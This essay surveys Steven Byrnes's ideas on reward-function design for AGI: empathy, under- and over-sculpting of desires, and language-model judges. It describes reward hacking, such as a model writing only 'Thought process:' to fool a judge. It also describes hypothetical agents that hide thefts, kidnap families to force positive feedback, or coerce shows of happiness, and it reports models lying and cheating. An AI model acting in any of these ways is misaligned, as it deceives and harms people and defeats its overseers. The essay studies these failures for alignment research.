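The special circuit would be unnecessary if, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023, empathy arises naturally in any agent that learns to predict its own rewards. On this theory, someone else's pain resembles your own, so a value function that has learned to dislike one will also dislike the other. Designers might then get some kindness without writing any code for it. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Your own pain brings a penalty every time, while another person's pain brings none unless some circuit supplies it. With enough experience, a value function should learn the difference, so Byrnes's argument seems stronger for agents that keep learning.

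History is harder for Byrnes to explain. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* observed that people kept slaves for thousands of years and saw them suffer every day, usually without objecting. Most people today eat meat. The commenter thinks people get much of their morality from culture and reasoning, and absorb it until they feel it strongly. Byrnes's theory can account for the slave owners, since they had all five ways of avoiding sympathy. But if the same innate circuit is compatible with both slavery and its abolition, copying it into a machine wouldn't determine whom the machine cared about.

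The theory is also hard to test because it is flexible. When a reader of *Social drives 1* proposed experiments, such as measuring whether people's faces can show admiration and hostility at once, Byrnes answered that he could easily explain either result. He would trust tracing the neurons more. Until someone traces them, his account is a possible design for a reward function, and people's kindness is only weak evidence that the brain uses it.

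### Desires that fit too closely or too loosely

Byrnes uses the term "sculpting" for the process that fits an agent's desires to its reward function, and he thinks both too much and too little of it are dangerous.

Suppose two agents earn a point whenever someone thanks them. At first, people thank them every time they help and at no other time. Each agent's desires are two weights, one for helping and one for getting thanks. The weights start at different random values in each agent and change by the same rule as the rat's salt predictor.

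| Stage of training | First agent (helping, thanks) | Second agent (helping, thanks) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6, 0 | 0, 0.6 |
| After help that always brings thanks | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| After help without thanks, and thanks without help | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

If developers stop the updates after the second stage, the first agent mostly wants to help and the second mostly wants thanks. Both have had the same experiences and predict every reward correctly, so their random starting weights decide what each one wants. Byrnes calls this under-sculpting. If the updates continue, some help goes unnoticed and some thanks come from flattery or threats, so both agents end up wanting only thanks. Byrnes's own example of this over-sculpting is an agent that kidnaps people's families to make them give positive feedback.

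Stopping the updates early is a compromise that works only if the agent learns what its designers meant before it learns the loopholes, and Byrnes doubts that it will. A person who discovers a lie gets annoyed at once, and an agent can easily learn to predict that. It may learn to avoid getting caught before it learns anything about honesty, and stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire. Byrnes prefers to pause only some updates in some situations, as he thinks the brain does with its predictors for people.

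An agent whose desires no longer update also has to apply its old concepts to new situations. Suppose it wants to be helpful and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. This might be helpful in one sense but manipulative in another. A person who was unsure could imagine the case from several angles and notice how each one felt. An agent without human social instincts has no such reactions, so its choice might depend on details of its code that nobody had thought about.

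Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because of how they use phrases such as "human flourishing". The phrase largely means "whatever is good for people", so people use their whole moral sense to decide whether it fits a strange case. The concept itself then seems to them to give sensible answers everywhere. A machine that had learned only which examples people apply the phrase to could give very different answers.

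### Letting a language model judge

The same commenter who raised slavery doubted that machines would lack moral reactions. Models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unusual moral cases, using intuitions from human writing and from their training on written principles. If this reasoning is good enough, developers could use a language model to do the scoring instead of looking for a short piece of code.

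At AI companies, developers already write down principles, such as "don't mislead the user", and a judge model uses them to score another model's answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* pointed to Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its Claude models should behave, as a source of such rewards. Unlike an evaluator that scores plans without understanding them, the judge has to understand the answers, but it can apply a rule about honesty to an answer that nobody foresaw.

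Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a different kind of learned evaluator in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards that come from measurements of the world. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would choose a reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the user was unhappy with the results, that feedback would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton argue that such a system could correct a badly chosen measure before it did much damage.

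This could work well for an AI fitness coach, because the user would soon notice bad advice and the coach would have little power over the user's answers. Byrnes objects that a more capable agent could raise its score by controlling the feedback. If the reward depends on signs of happiness and distress, the agent can force or modify people to show more happiness and less distress. Updating the network wouldn't help once the agent had power over the people whose reactions were used to update it.

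Language-model judges have produced good results on some open-ended tasks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained a model on medical questions, each with its own checklist of what a good answer should contain. On a test of realistic health conversations, the best version scored about 30% higher than a model whose judge gave an overall rating without a checklist. Wong and colleagues' judge also did far better than their probe on short biographies.

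Language models used as judges make mistakes that another model can learn to exploit in training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that several judges often accepted an "answer" that was only a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only such openings. The judge had known answers to compare against, which should make judging easier than it is for an essay on how to live. Developers can quickly fix a mistake this obvious. It is harder to fix a judge that accepts a persuasive falsehood, because the people checking it may believe the falsehood too.

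A judge that reads only answers is still a behaviourist reward, so it can't penalise a theft that leaves no trace in those answers, no matter how well it understands theft.

### Why Byrnes doubts that the results carry over

Byrnes's doubts come from his view that today's chatbots behave well because they imitate people. According to *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), when a language model produces a skilful piece of text, it is nearly always because people would write something similar in that situation. The kind of agent he expects would instead produce the same text as part of a plan to get something it wants.

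An error in the reward can do more harm when an agent has learned nearly everything from rewards. A chatbot trained too hard on a flawed judge may end up repeating the word "bean", which is useless but harmless. Developers prevent this by limiting how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. That limit wouldn't suit the agent, which would need large changes to become capable at all. The agent could also use its abilities to find plans that the flawed reward scored highly, as a person might plan a coup.

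Developers now also train language models with rewards for solving problems, which makes the distinction less sharp. Byrnes acknowledges this and says such models have often lied and cheated. He expects more of this training to dilute the good habits they picked up from human writing. The OpenAI model that sided more with its grader as training went on fits his prediction, though it came from a run without safety training. If developers can keep adding this kind of training without losing the good habits, his case for a separate theory of reward functions will be much weaker.

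### How close anyone is to working code

Byrnes has tried to turn his theory of social instincts into a design. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes three parts a programmer would need.

| Part | Possible method | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for emotions in the AI's world model | Let the AI watch videos of people, then find the concepts with interpretability tools | A detailed account of human emotions |
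| Attention to people | Detect faces and speech, and reward the AI for thinking about people | A reliable way to settle who counts |
| Social rewards | Use videos for sympathy and live conversations for approval | The right strength for each reward |

Ordinary machine learning can already supply the detectors for faces and speech, but the labels are much harder to supply. Byrnes would also consider giving the AI emotions of its own, so that it could recognise them in others the way he thinks people do. This complicates his wish to leave out spite, since an AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it.

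The strengths matter because an agent driven by sympathy alone would make people blissful whether or not they wanted it, and one with almost no sympathy wouldn't care what happened to them. Byrnes reasons that some setting in between should let sympathy matter without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know what it is. Testing different settings on a weak agent might not reveal it, because the balance could change once the agent had more power than the people around it.

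Approval has a more basic problem. Suppose developers make the AI want the approval of its supervisor, Hugh. Hugh is pleased every time the AI earns a reward, but the AI is honest only some of those times. It will probably learn to please Hugh rather than to be honest, for the same reason the agent in the first example learned to hide its thefts.

Byrnes therefore hopes to start from a strong built-in dislike of confusion and delight in understanding things, rather than from approval. He thinks that in some people, himself included, these feelings grow into pride in being honest and in sharing what they have worked out. He isn't sure how this happens, and in a dialogue he wrote between his optimistic and pessimistic sides, the pessimist calls the idea a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan". He says he has "no great plan" for controlling what such an AI would want.

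A reader of *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* suggested starting with something much smaller. Researchers could build a toy world simple enough for them to write down the whole reward function. In it, an agent must use some information but ignore the rest, like a programmer who has accidentally seen the answers to a test. The researchers could then penalise internal activity that at first goes along with cheating, vary the strength of the penalty, and record how quickly each agent learns to cheat anyway.
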